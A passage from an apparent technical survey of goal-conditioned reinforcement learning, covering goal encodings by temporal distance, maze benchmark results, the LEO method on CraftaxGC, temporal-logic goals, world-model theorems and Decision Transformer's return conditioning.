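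This procedure uses no reward function, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that it amounts to using hindsight relabelling as a complete algorithm. However, the score reflects how often the behaviour in the data led to g, averaged over the goals the agent was pursuing at the time, which can differ from how soon the best policy would reach g. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that learning from such scores still improves the policy, up to a small error, but the proof requires a filter that discards trajectories whose probability depended strongly on the commanded goal. The filter sometimes hurt performance, so they left it out of their main experiments.

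On an older set of six offline ant-maze tasks, the method beat every alternative on five. On the two tasks in the largest maze, it led implicit Q-learning, a strong offline method, by 7 to 9 percentage points, although implicit Q-learning did not relabel goals. In OGBench, it does far better than GCIVL when the agent is an ant, but when the agent is a simple point in the large maze, it scores 39% and GCIVL scores 45%.

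### Describing a goal by its distances

Contrastive learning produces a goal vector as a by-product. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, asked what the ideal goal encoding would be, and proposed the set of temporal distances to the goal from every state. With K states, the encoding is

z_g = [d*(s₁,g), d*(s₂,g), …, d*(s_K,g)].

In a six-cell corridor bent into a U, cells 1 and 6 lie side by side with a wall between them. Their coordinates differ by one column, but if each cell is encoded by the number of steps to every cell, cell 1 is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and cell 6 is [5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0].

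Park, Mann and Levine prove two properties of this encoding. The first is sufficiency, which means that some policy that receives only the current state and z_g does as well as the best possible policy. The proof constructs such a policy. It looks up the distance to the goal from each state an action may lead to, then chooses the action with the highest expected value of γ raised to that distance. In the corridor, an agent in cell 2 with cell 6 as its goal finds a distance of 5 at cell 1 and 3 at cell 3, so it moves to cell 3. The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but not that a network will learn it more easily from distances than from coordinates.

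The other property is invariance to noise. Two photographs of the same situation under different lighting are equally far from every state, so they receive the same encoding, as long as each observation can come from only one underlying state. The ant's pose can still affect the encoding, because standing at the goal with a leg raised is a different state from standing there with it lowered, and may take a few more steps to reach. But from the far side of a maze, a few steps are a small part of the total, so the encodings of the two poses should be similar.

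In practice, neither a complete list of states nor the distances between them is available, so Park, Mann and Levine use implicit Q-learning to learn a value function of the form V(s,g) ≈ u(s)·v(g) from the recordings. Schaul and colleagues tried this dot-product design in 2015, and with long enough vectors it can approximate any continuous function of a state and a goal. Park, Mann and Levine keep v(g), usually 256 numbers, as the goal encoding and train a separate policy on it with any offline algorithm.

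A comparison on 20 OGBench tasks tested this encoding against raw goals and four other learned encodings. On the 13 tasks with numerical states, GCIVL's average success rose from 34% with raw goals to 41%, and contrastive learning's rose from 33% to 39%. The average for a third algorithm, based on imitation, rose from 20% to 23%, but another learned encoding also reached 23%. With GCIVL, most of the gain came from the five robot-arm tasks with cubes, drawers and puzzles, where average success rose from 30% to 50%. On the seven mazes, it rose from 35% to 37%. Success on the large ant maze rose from 16% to 28%, but it fell from 47% to 31% on a task where the ant dribbles a ball.

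On the seven tasks with camera images, the encoding was best or tied for best on five but scored zero on two button puzzles, where raw images scored 22% and 65%. This is likely because a separate goal encoding prevents the network from comparing the current image and the goal image point by point, which it can do when the program stacks the two raw images before the first layer. When the researchers processed the raw images separately, success on both puzzles also fell to zero.

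### Supplying the exact distances

If temporal distances make a good encoding, exact distances should work at least as well as learned approximations. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026). They divided each maze into cells, picked up to 256 recorded states as landmarks, and computed the shortest path from every landmark to every cell. They then replaced the learned goal encoding with the list of path lengths from the landmarks to the goal's cell and changed nothing else. The table gives success rates in percent.

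| Maze | Algorithm | Learned encoding | Exact distances | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
| Point, large | GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to +10.5) |
| Ant, medium | GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to +1.1) |
| Ant, large | GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to +6.9) |
| Humanoid, medium | GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | +6.4 (+1.5 to +11.4) |
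| Point, medium | Contrastive | 37.8 | 57.4 | +19.5 (+5.4 to +33.7) |
| Point, large | Contrastive | 35.4 | 43.0 | +7.6 (−18.8 to +34.1) |
| Ant, medium | Contrastive | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to +9.7) |
| Ant, large | Contrastive | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.2) |

Six of the nine differences are indistinguishable from zero. Exact distances helped in two of the other three comparisons and hurt in one. Several intervals are wide, and the medium ant maze had only two training runs per encoding with contrastive learning, so moderate effects could have gone unnoticed. But the results show no sign of the general improvement that would be expected if inaccurate distances were limiting these agents' performance.

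Sakib and colleagues tested whether the learned distances were already accurate enough by adding random noise to the exact distances, either to all of them or only to the longest quarter. To measure the effect on the encoding, they used it to estimate the distance between a state and a goal as the shortest route through any landmark, then correlated the estimates with the true distances. The strongest noise on the longest distances left nearby goals almost perfectly ordered but lowered the correlation for distant goals from 1.00 to −0.41, so distant goals tended to appear in reverse order. On the large ant maze, success fell by 6.4 points for GCIVL and 5.1 for contrastive learning, and neither drop was distinguishable from chance. None of the 16 noise settings changed success by more than 7.6 points. The large point maze with contrastive learning may be an exception, since success fell from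 43% to between 15% and 32%, but each noisy version had only two runs and the results varied widely.

They then gave each cell a list of random numbers, which identified the cell but held no information about distance. GCIVL reached 31.9% of goals on the large ant maze with this code, compared with 30.0% with exact distances, 32.2% with the learned encoding and only 15.7% with the raw goal state. Re-encoding the goal therefore helped, but the random code helped about as much as the others. A plausible reason is that all three encodings remove the ant's irrelevant pose and make places easy to tell apart.

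### Encoding where the agent is

The same random code had a far larger effect when it was added to the current state, where it described the agent's own position, instead of to the goal. It brought GCIVL to about 71% on the large ant maze. Exact distances used the same way brought it to about 65%, and they worked better with noise added. Neighbouring cells have almost the same distances to everything, so exact distances distinguish them poorly.

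These codes require a map of the maze. Sakib and colleagues also tried a version that needs only the agent's coordinates. It adds 256 numbers to the state, the sines and cosines of 128 random combinations of x and y:

[ s, sin(2πB·(x,y)), cos(2πB·(x,y)) ],

where B is a fixed table of random frequencies. Together with the learned dual encoding of the goal, this raised GCIVL's success on the large ant maze from 32% to 84%, about the level that contrastive learning reaches without help. On the medium humanoid maze it roughly doubled success. With raw goals, success on the large ant maze rose from 15.7% to 71.0%. The learned goal encoding was therefore still worth about 13 points, but the encoding of the agent's position was worth over 50.

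It is unclear why the wave encoding works. Widening the policy network made no difference, and rescaling the coordinates to match the other inputs cut success from 32% to 7%. Waves about eight cells long worked best and waves half a cell long worked worst, so it seems to help if nearby places have somewhat similar codes.

The finding that goal distances hardly matter also depends on how the network processes them. Sakib and colleagues replaced the usual joined list with cross-attention, in which the current state determines which landmark distances the network uses. When both the policy and the value function processed the goal this way, the success rate on the large ant maze was 63% with exact distances and 36% with the learned encoding. A good goal encoding can evidently help if the network is able to use it. Park, Mann and Levine had found a similar result on the same maze. A policy trained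 directly on the value function that produced their encoding succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 28% for a separate policy that received the encoding as an input. The direct method did worse than the separate policy on the other five tasks they checked.

Park, Mann and Levine had also tested exact distances in a puzzle where pressing a button switches it and its neighbours on or off. Learning was much faster and more successful than with the raw board, but they used distances to encode both the goal and the current state. Given the maze results, much of the gain may come from encoding the current state this way.

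All of the new evidence comes from simulated mazes with numerical states and no randomness in their layout. The exact-distance test did not cover camera images or robot arms, and dual encodings had helped GCIVL most on the arm tasks. Sakib and colleagues tried cross-attention on two arm tasks, where it was slightly worse on one and no better on the other. Adding position codes also requires knowing which inputs give the agent's position. A robot arm surrounded by several objects has no single pair of coordinates that serves as that position.

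### Deeper networks and a sense of direction

A sufficiently powerful network might work out the layout of a maze from raw coordinates. Most work in this area uses networks with two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used far deeper networks for contrastive reinforcement learning. To train these networks, they added shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block, along with other standard stabilising techniques. Their agents explored for themselves instead of learning from recordings, and the goals were positions, not whole states.

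The measure was how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. When the networks grew from 4 to 64 layers, the count rose from 13 to 649 for a humanoid in the open, from 11 to 286 for an ant in a winding maze, and from 308 to 762 for an arm pushing an object. Progress often came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked there. In one maze, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault the wall. The largest networks had 1,024 layers in the two parts that compute the score, but the policy had only 512 because training became unstable beyond that.

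The learned scores suggest why depth helped. In a maze where the agent must first move away from the goal, the 4-layer network gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, including some behind a wall, while the 64-layer network's scores followed the corridor. To separate better learning from better exploration, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. So depth helped the agent both find good data and learn more from it.

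Deeper networks do not always help, however. Methods that combine hindsight relabelling with ordinary Q-learning gained nothing beyond four layers. Training the humanoid with 64 layers took 11 hours instead of 1.5. For agents that learn from recordings, success fell sharply between 4 and 64 layers on two of three OGBench tasks and improved slightly on the third. These agents cannot benefit from better exploration, which could explain why extra depth failed to help but not why it made performance worse.

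Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, kept the network shallow and changed what the policy receives. In ordinary contrastive learning, the network that scores actions learns a goal vector v(g), but the policy still sees raw coordinates. In their October 2026 method, the program encodes both the goal and the agent's present achieved goal, φ(s), and takes the difference:

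Δ = v(g) − v(φ(s)).

The policy receives the full state, along with the direction and length of Δ. While collecting experience, the agent heads for places it has already visited that score well against the final goal. At test time, it heads for the final goal.

Averaged over five training runs per task, final success was higher than with ordinary contrastive learning on seven of nine tasks. The largest gain was on an arm-pushing task, from 4% to 55%. A raw-goal policy with the same number of parameters reached only 5% on that task, so the gain did not come merely from a larger network. Gains in mazes were smaller, for example from 18% to 30% in a large ant maze. On a task where the ant had to move a ball, success fell from 23% to 13%. The intermediate targets apparently caused the drop, since a version that always headed for the final goal reached 21%.

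The trained policies rely on the direction. When Swaminathan and colleagues reversed the direction in a maze with a wheeled robot and left everything else unchanged, success dropped from 46% to 0.2%. But Δ depends on the agent's position as much as on the goal, so the experiment can't show whether the position or the goal was better encoded. More accurate distances also didn't guarantee better control. In a simple U-shaped maze, the correlation between learned distances and true route lengths was 0.76 with the new method and 0.47 with the old one, but average success over training was about 85% for both.

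## Conditions in a survival game: goals that many states satisfy

A target state works as a goal in a fixed maze because the agent can return to the same place in every episode. Craftax is a survival game in which the agent gathers wood and stone, makes tools, fights creatures and descends through a dungeon. The game generates a new world for each episode and shows the agent only part of it. A screen from an earlier episode makes no sense as a goal there, because it shows a landscape that no longer exists. When Matthews and colleagues turned the game into a goal-conditioned benchmark, CraftaxGC, they therefore used conditions as goals.

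A condition, or predicate, is a test that a state passes or fails, such as holding one coal or standing beside a furnace. The full benchmark has 512 conditions, and a version based on the simpler game Craftax-Classic has 136. They cover the items the agent carries, the blocks and creatures next to it, its tools and enchantments, and the dungeon level it has reached. Many are narrow, so having a furnace to the agent's right is a separate goal from having one to its left, and an agent with five pieces of wood fails the test for having four.

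Matthews and colleagues wrote the list in advance, and a program checks every condition from the agent's observation. During training, the program picks the agent's goal at random from those the agent has already achieved at least once, perhaps by accident. When the agent achieves the goal, the program picks another and play continues from the same spot.

### Many goals per state

In one frame of the game, the agent has a stone pickaxe and five pieces of wood, and there is a furnace to its right. The agent has achieved at least three goals at once, and many other frames satisfy each of them. φ returns a list of 512 yes-or-no values because, as with the sets of cells on the five-by-five grid, there is no single goal to return.

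The usual form of hindsight relabelling does not work here, because the agent can achieve several goals at once. A program could pick one of them at random, but it would often pick something like standing next to grass, which does little to help the agent learn to find coal. Contrastive reinforcement learning has a more basic problem, because it uses a later state as the goal, while a goal here is a property that many different states share. For their comparisons, Matthews and colleagues tried several adapted forms of hindsight relabelling. The best one made two extra copies of each stretch of experience, one with a random goal and one with a goal the agent had achieved at the end of the stretch.

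### One network, every goal

Kaelbling's all-goals updating avoids the choice, and it takes little computation with a small table. But a network that takes the goal as an input has to process each step once for every goal, which means 512 times in CraftaxGC.

The method that Matthews and colleagues propose, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), moves the goal from the input of the network to its output. The network receives only the observation, and it outputs a table of Q-values with one row for each goal and one column for each action. To pursue a goal, the agent looks up that goal's row and takes the action with the highest value. Training minimises

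L = ( **R**(s′) + γ maxₐ′ **Q**(s′,a′) − **Q**(s,a) )²,

where **R** and **Q** are vectors with one entry per goal, and the maximum is taken separately for each entry. The commanded goal doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

Suppose the agent has three pieces of wood and chops a fourth. The table shows how this step updates the Q-values for three of the 512 goals, using invented values and γ = 0.99.

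| Goal | Reward | Highest Q-value after the step | New target for this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold four wood | 1 | not used, since the goal is complete | 1 |
| Hold five wood | 0 | 0.90 | 0.891 |
| Hold one coal | 0 | 0.20 | 0.198 |

The network produces all the rows in a single pass, so the extra goals add little computing time. With 512 goals, LEO ran 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. Relabelling every step with every goal was 264 times slower than LEO, so Matthews and colleagues did not train an agent that way.

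The method has a stability problem. For nearly every goal, the recorded actions were taken for some other purpose, and the Q-values often grew without limit. An agent can earn at most 1 per goal, so Matthews and colleagues restricted all the estimates to between 0 and 1, and did the same for the methods they compared.

### Gains on hard goals, losses on easy ones

The benefit depended on the number of goals. On the 136-goal version, LEO had a higher average success rate than PQN, the Q-learning algorithm it is built on, but a lower one than PQN with hindsight relabelling. Plain PPO, which learns only from the commanded goal, also did relatively well. On the 512-goal version, PPO and PQN both did poorly, hindsight relabelling helped PQN only slightly, and LEO was clearly better than all of them.

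The likely reason is that most episodes in the larger game end before the agent reaches the commanded goal. PPO and PQN then have no example of success to learn from, whereas LEO can learn from whatever else the agent achieved. In a further test that supports this explanation, Matthews and colleagues trained agents on random subsets of the 512 goals. PPO's average success fell steadily as the subset grew, while LEO's levelled off at about 150 goals. But agents learned to make a stone pickaxe more reliably when the set was larger, probably because pursuing other goals took them through the intermediate steps.

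LEO often did worse than the simpler methods on easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to late fusion, in which the network combines the observation and the goal only at the end. A network with early fusion receives the goal at the input, so it can use all its layers for a single task, such as finding the nearest tree. LEO's layers have to produce a summary of the scene that works for all 512 goals, and the agent then uses only one row of the result.

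Their remedy, Dual LEO, trains a LEO network and a conventional goal-conditioned network on the same experience. In the version based on PQN, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two:

Q = α Q_LEO + (1 − α) Q_conventional,

with α = 0.3 working best. Suppose the goal is one coal, and the conventional network has never seen a successful attempt, so its values are near zero for every action. If LEO gives 0.20 to walking toward a cave and 0.10 to walking away, the averages are 0.06 and 0.03, and LEO's preference decides. Some of these attempts succeed, and the conventional network learns from them. If it later gives 0.5 and 0.9 to the same two actions, the averages become 0.41 and 0.66, so its own preference now decides.

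This is roughly what happened in training. The LEO network learned to get coal early in training, but not well. With the LEO network's help, the conventional network then learned to do it reliably, which a network of that kind never managed when trained alone. By the end of training, the LEO network was poor at getting coal. At an early checkpoint in the smaller game, only the LEO network could achieve the nine hardest of the goals that at least one network could achieve.

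In a second version, PPO chooses the actions, and an extra training term pulls its policy toward the action that LEO rates highest. This version had the best final average on both goal sets, by a wide margin on the larger one and a narrow margin on the smaller.

The benchmark is still far from solved. After a billion steps on the full game, the PQN version of Dual LEO had a success rate that rounded to zero on more than half of the 512 goals. It put a furnace to its right in 95% of attempts and made a stone pickaxe in 87%. It held one coal in 57%, two in 23% and five in none. It reached the first dungeon level below the surface in 20% of attempts and almost never got deeper. Some of these figures reflect how the designers worded the conditions. The agent succeeded at holding two arrows in 81% of attempts but at holding one in only 1%, which suggests that the game supplies arrows in pairs.

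### Why the set of goals must be finite

A network with one row per goal can't accept a goal that has no row. It also treats the goals as an unordered list, so only the layers that all rows share can make use of the fact that two target positions are neighbours. The goal-conditioned networks of Schaul and colleagues had neither restriction.

Matthews and colleagues extended LEO to ant mazes by laying a grid over the floor and replacing each target with the nearest grid point. LEO beat the alternatives in a small maze and roughly matched the best of them in a larger one. The grid works because the floor has only two dimensions. Ten grid points along each give 100 rows, whereas ten values for each of the 29 numbers in an ant's full state would give 10²⁹. Continuous actions also slow training, because the policy must produce a separate action for each goal, and updating all of them cut training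 speed by about 70%.

The program must also be able to test every goal at every step. Where these tests take a lot of computation, it could test fewer goals. Dual LEO did about as well when each update covered a random 60% of the goals.

### Conditions on a whole trajectory

No condition on a single state can express "reach A, then B, never touching C". An agent standing at B may or may not have been to A first, so the test has to look at the trajectory. Linear temporal logic provides an exact notation for such goals. In the version used by Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, a labelling function lists the basic conditions that are true in each state, much as the CraftaxGC program does. Formulas combine these conditions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators for time, including F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". The example becomes

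F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C.

No finite episode can confirm that an agent has satisfied this formula, since the agent might still touch C later. If C matters only until the agent has finished, a better formula is

¬C U (A ∧ (¬C U B)),

which means that the agent avoids C until it reaches A, and from then on avoids C until it reaches B.

A standard procedure turns a formula into an automaton, a simple device that tracks progress. The automaton for the second formula has four states: waiting for A, waiting for B, finished and failed. The policy needs the automaton's state as an input as well as the environment's, because an agent halfway between A and B should head for A if the automaton is waiting for A, and for B if it is waiting for B.

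There are infinitely many formulas, so a row for each is impossible, and the goal has to be an input again. Jackermeier and Abate find the paths through the automaton that lead to success, and describe each as a sequence of conditions to reach and conditions to avoid. The network receives such a sequence instead of the formula itself. In the example, the sequence is "reach A, avoid C", then "reach B, avoid C". One part of the network encodes each set of conditions, and a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, combines these encodings into a single goal vector.

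Training covers many such sequences. Given a new formula, the agent compares the possible sequences using its learned value function and follows the one with the highest value. For example, if the task is to reach a green or yellow zone without entering a blue one, the agent can choose yellow if a blue zone lies in front of the green one. The policy also receives the later parts of the sequence while working on the current one. A policy that received only the current subgoal might go to the nearest blue zone even when another blue zone is much closer to the green one it must visit next.

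An earlier system, LTL2Action, encoded the grammatical structure of the formula. As *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) points out, the policy then has to learn from experience what "until" and "eventually" mean, and it can't handle tasks without an end, such as moving between two zones forever. An automaton already contains the meaning of the operators. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, use automata whose states carry a structured description, from which they compute the goal encoding. They build the automaton as the agent needs it, and their method copes with complex formulas on which earlier ones fail. The test formulas in this field can be long. One from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) is

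¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))),

or "avoid a until b, then avoid c until d, then avoid e until f".

### What a policy's choices reveal about its environment

Because these goals have exact meanings, we can prove what an agent must have learned to achieve them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a policy which does well on a rich enough set of sequential goals determines an approximate world model. This model is an estimate of every transition probability P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Anyone who can give the policy goals and see which actions it chooses can calculate these estimates without observing the environment.

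The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, whose probabilities don't change over time. The goals require a condition to hold now, at the next step or eventually, and they can be combined in sequence or with "or". The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The policy always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and for every goal g up to depth n it must satisfy

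P(success | π, g) ≥ (1 − δ) max P(success | any policy, g).

Here δ is a limit on regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance. If δ = 0.2 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

The proof works by giving the agent goals that act as bets. Suppose a step east from an icy cell succeeds with probability 0.3. The agent can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can begin with action L, then try the step ten times and succeed at most k times, or it can begin with action R, then try the step ten times and succeed more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the step succeeds, so its first action is a bet on whether there will be more than k successes.

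| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | R |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | R |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | L |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | L |

The best agent switches from R to L at k = 3. Richens and colleagues subtract one half from the switching point and divide by the number of attempts, here ten, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. A less capable agent gives a less precise estimate. If δ = 0.5, the agent may switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate after ten attempts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

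In general, the error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where P is the true probability. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt takes two subgoals and the bet takes one. For the icy cell and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. Rare events are harder to recover. With ten attempts, the best first action is L for every k whenever the probability is below about 6.7%, so the agent's choices can't distinguish a rare outcome from an impossible one.

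When a goal must be met immediately after the first action, the agent can choose well by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely. It would choose the same action if the chances were 30% and 20% as if they were 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on all such one-step goals leave every transition probability completely undetermined. In the extreme case, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities.

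### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, since a system trained without an explicit model of the world would have to learn one anyway. The theorem supports this only in a narrow sense, because it does not show that the agent uses such a model to plan, or that any part of its network stores one.

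Their experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and an agent that learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agent's experience grew. The recovery worked even though the agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agent was built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that this model can be extracted from the agent's choices, and leaves open how well the method would work on an agent built without one.

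Requiring competence on every goal is also a severe demand. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect policy of a common type, which depends only on the present state and the goal, can keep δ below a fixed level as goals grow deeper. Small errors can compound, so an agent that does 1% worse than the best policy on each subgoal falls to half the best success rate after 69 subgoals. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets a maximum depth and whose proof needs only a small family of goals. But it means an agent's guarantee may stop holding before the goals are deep enough to give accurate estimates.

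Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time, so that an agent's ignorance of one part of the world doesn't invalidate the guarantee for another. Their procedure compares each estimate with the true probability, so it works only in environments where that probability has already been measured. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the assumption differently, by requiring low regret only on average over the betting goals. Its result also covers policies that choose at random, but bounds only the average error, so the estimate for any particular transition may still be poor.

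Most practical agents, including those in CraftaxGC, see only part of their environment. Nayebi notes that when two hidden situations look identical to an agent, its bets reflect a mixture of the two situations' probabilities. He proves that a capable agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions, provided the goals test those predictions. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of what the agent will observe, assuming the environment can be reset so that similar histories recur.

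Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, recovers the hidden transition probabilities, but only by stating the goals in terms of hidden states. An agent can then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Only its first action, a bet, needs to draw on its knowledge of the world. After that, it can move at random and still do as well as possible, since it will eventually make all the required attempts. Cifuentes warns that the result may fail if slow success counts for less than quick success, as it does for any agent trained with a discount factor below 1.

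## A target score as the goal: Decision Transformer

A total score, like a formula such as "reach A, then B, never touching C", describes a whole trajectory. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a policy whose goal g is the total reward it should collect in an episode. A user can ask for 50 points or 500. The environment's reward function determines the score, and an episode meets the goal if its rewards add up to the number the user asked for.

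### Why a score is not a set of states

Suppose that each move on the five-by-five grid subtracts one point and the episode ends in the bottom right corner. The shortest route from the top left scores −8, and a longer one may score −20. Both end in the same cell, so no set of cells corresponds to the goal "finish with −8", and no map φ can compute the achieved score from the cell alone. If the state also includes a running total, as it included the automaton's state for temporal logic, the goal is the set of final states in which the total is −8.

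Decision Transformer keeps track of the score by changing the goal as the episode proceeds. Its input is the return-to-go, the total reward still to be collected from the present step to the end:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

If the user asks for a total score of −8 and the first move earns a reward of −1, the return-to-go becomes −7. The number given to the network therefore changes during the episode, even though the user's request stays the same.

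### Two proposals from 2019

Two groups proposed commanding a score in December 2019. Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), suggested making reward an input. A Q-function takes an action and predicts a return, whereas an upside-down agent takes a desired return and produces an action. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an algorithm whose commands have two parts, a return R and a number of steps h in which to obtain it. In a small environment, a program can work out the response by counting:

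B(a|s,R,h) = Nₐ(s,R,h) / N(s,R,h).

Here N is the number of recorded stretches that start in s, last h steps and earn R, and Nₐ is the number of those that begin with action a. In their toy example, action a₁ in state s₀ earns 2 points and leads to s₁, where the only action, a₃, loses 1 point. Action a₂ in s₀ earns 1 point and ends the episode.

| State | Desired return | Steps | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
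| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

To score one point, the agent takes a₂ if one step remains and a₁ if two remain. In larger environments, a neural network replaces the counting. To improve, the agent keeps its best episodes and sets new target returns between their average return and one standard deviation above it.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently arrived at nearly the same method. They reasoned that an episode with a mediocre score is a perfect demonstration of how to get that score, an idea similar to the one behind Ghosh and colleagues' supervised learning from relabelled goals. They got much better results when they multiplied an encoding of the target into every layer of the network, because a network that receives the target as one more input can learn to ignore it. They acknowledged that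 their method still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement-learning algorithms.

### Returns, states and actions in one sequence

These earlier agents gathered new episodes as they learned. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning and used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which reads a sequence of items called tokens and predicts what comes next. To Decision Transformer, a trajectory is the sequence

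R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T.

Separate learned layers turn returns, states and actions into vectors of equal length, and the program adds an encoding of the time step. The network receives only the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K was 30 or 50 in the Atari video games.

At each state token, the network has to predict the action that followed in the recording. When actions are continuous, training minimises the average of

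‖ aₜ − π(R̂ₜ₋ₖ₊₁, sₜ₋ₖ₊₁, aₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, R̂ₜ, sₜ) ‖²,

where k is the number of steps in view. When actions come from a short list, the loss instead penalises the network for giving the recorded action a low probability. There is no value function and no discounting.

If a recorded episode has rewards of 0, 2, 0 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 5, 3 and 3. Training labels each action with its return-to-go and treats it as an example of what to do when asked for that many points. This is hindsight relabelling with scores, since whoever controlled the agent during the recording need not have been aiming for 5. When the trained policy acts, the user chooses the initial target score and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives.

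### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues mainly compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that deliberately gives low values to actions missing from the recordings. For four Atari games, they used 500,000 recorded steps, 1% of the experience another agent gathered during training. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, Decision Transformer scored 268 in Breakout against 211 for CQL, 106 against 112 in Pong, and 2.5 against 1.7 in Seaquest, but only 15 against 104 in Qbert. On nine sets of recordings of simulated walking and running, where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and plain imitation 46.4.

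The largest difference between Decision Transformer and CQL came in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key in the first room to open a door two rooms later. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. CQL has to pass information about the reward back through every step in between, whereas the return-to-go token carries it directly to the first step.

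Much of this success may come from imitating good episodes. In the key task, cloning only the successful episodes worked as well as Decision Transformer. On eight sets of movement recordings, cloning the best 10% of the data gave an average score within two points of Decision Transformer's. In the Atari games, where data was scarce, Decision Transformer did much better than a clone of the best 10%, which scored only 2.5 in Pong. It could apparently learn from poor episodes too. Asking for a higher return generally produced one, and in Seaquest, Decision Transformer could even exceed the best score in the recordings.

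The transformer may have mattered less than the conditioning. *RvS* (2021), by Emmons and colleagues, conditions policies on two kinds of outcome, goal states and average future reward, and uses a small ordinary network instead of a transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this network matched Decision Transformer on most of the movement recordings. Memory did matter in the Atari games. When Chen and colleagues gave the transformer only the present step, its score in Pong fell from 106 to 2.5.

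### When a high score is luck

Suppose each episode consists of one choice. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 5 or −15 with equal chance, averaging −5. The recordings contain 1,000 episodes, half of them safe and half gambles. About 250 episodes returned 5, and all of them were gambles. A policy trained on these recordings and given a target score of 5 therefore always gambles, and averages −5. Imitating the recordings without any target would have averaged −2.

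The losing gambles are in the data too, but under the label −15, so they do not count against gambling when the request is for 5. In general, with unlimited data, the policy learns

π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s),

where β is the policy that produced the recordings. For the gamble and g = 5, this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1. The formula favours actions that often led to exactly this score, whatever else they led to.

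The example closely follows one in *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), where a safe action gives a reward of 1 and two gambles average −5 and −2.5. In the simpler example, a user who knew the odds could ask for 1 and get the safe action. In the paper's version, the milder gamble also returns 1 half the time, so a policy asked for 1 takes that gamble in a third of episodes and averages −0.17. The paper's trained Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at its best target, while CQL always took the safe action and scored 1. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better with five million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

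A commanded goal has no influence on where a step leads, but a score read off afterwards carries information about how the chance events turned out. Among the episodes labelled 5, the gamble always wins. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reliably achieve an outcome z only if knowing z would not change the odds of any state along the way:

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z).

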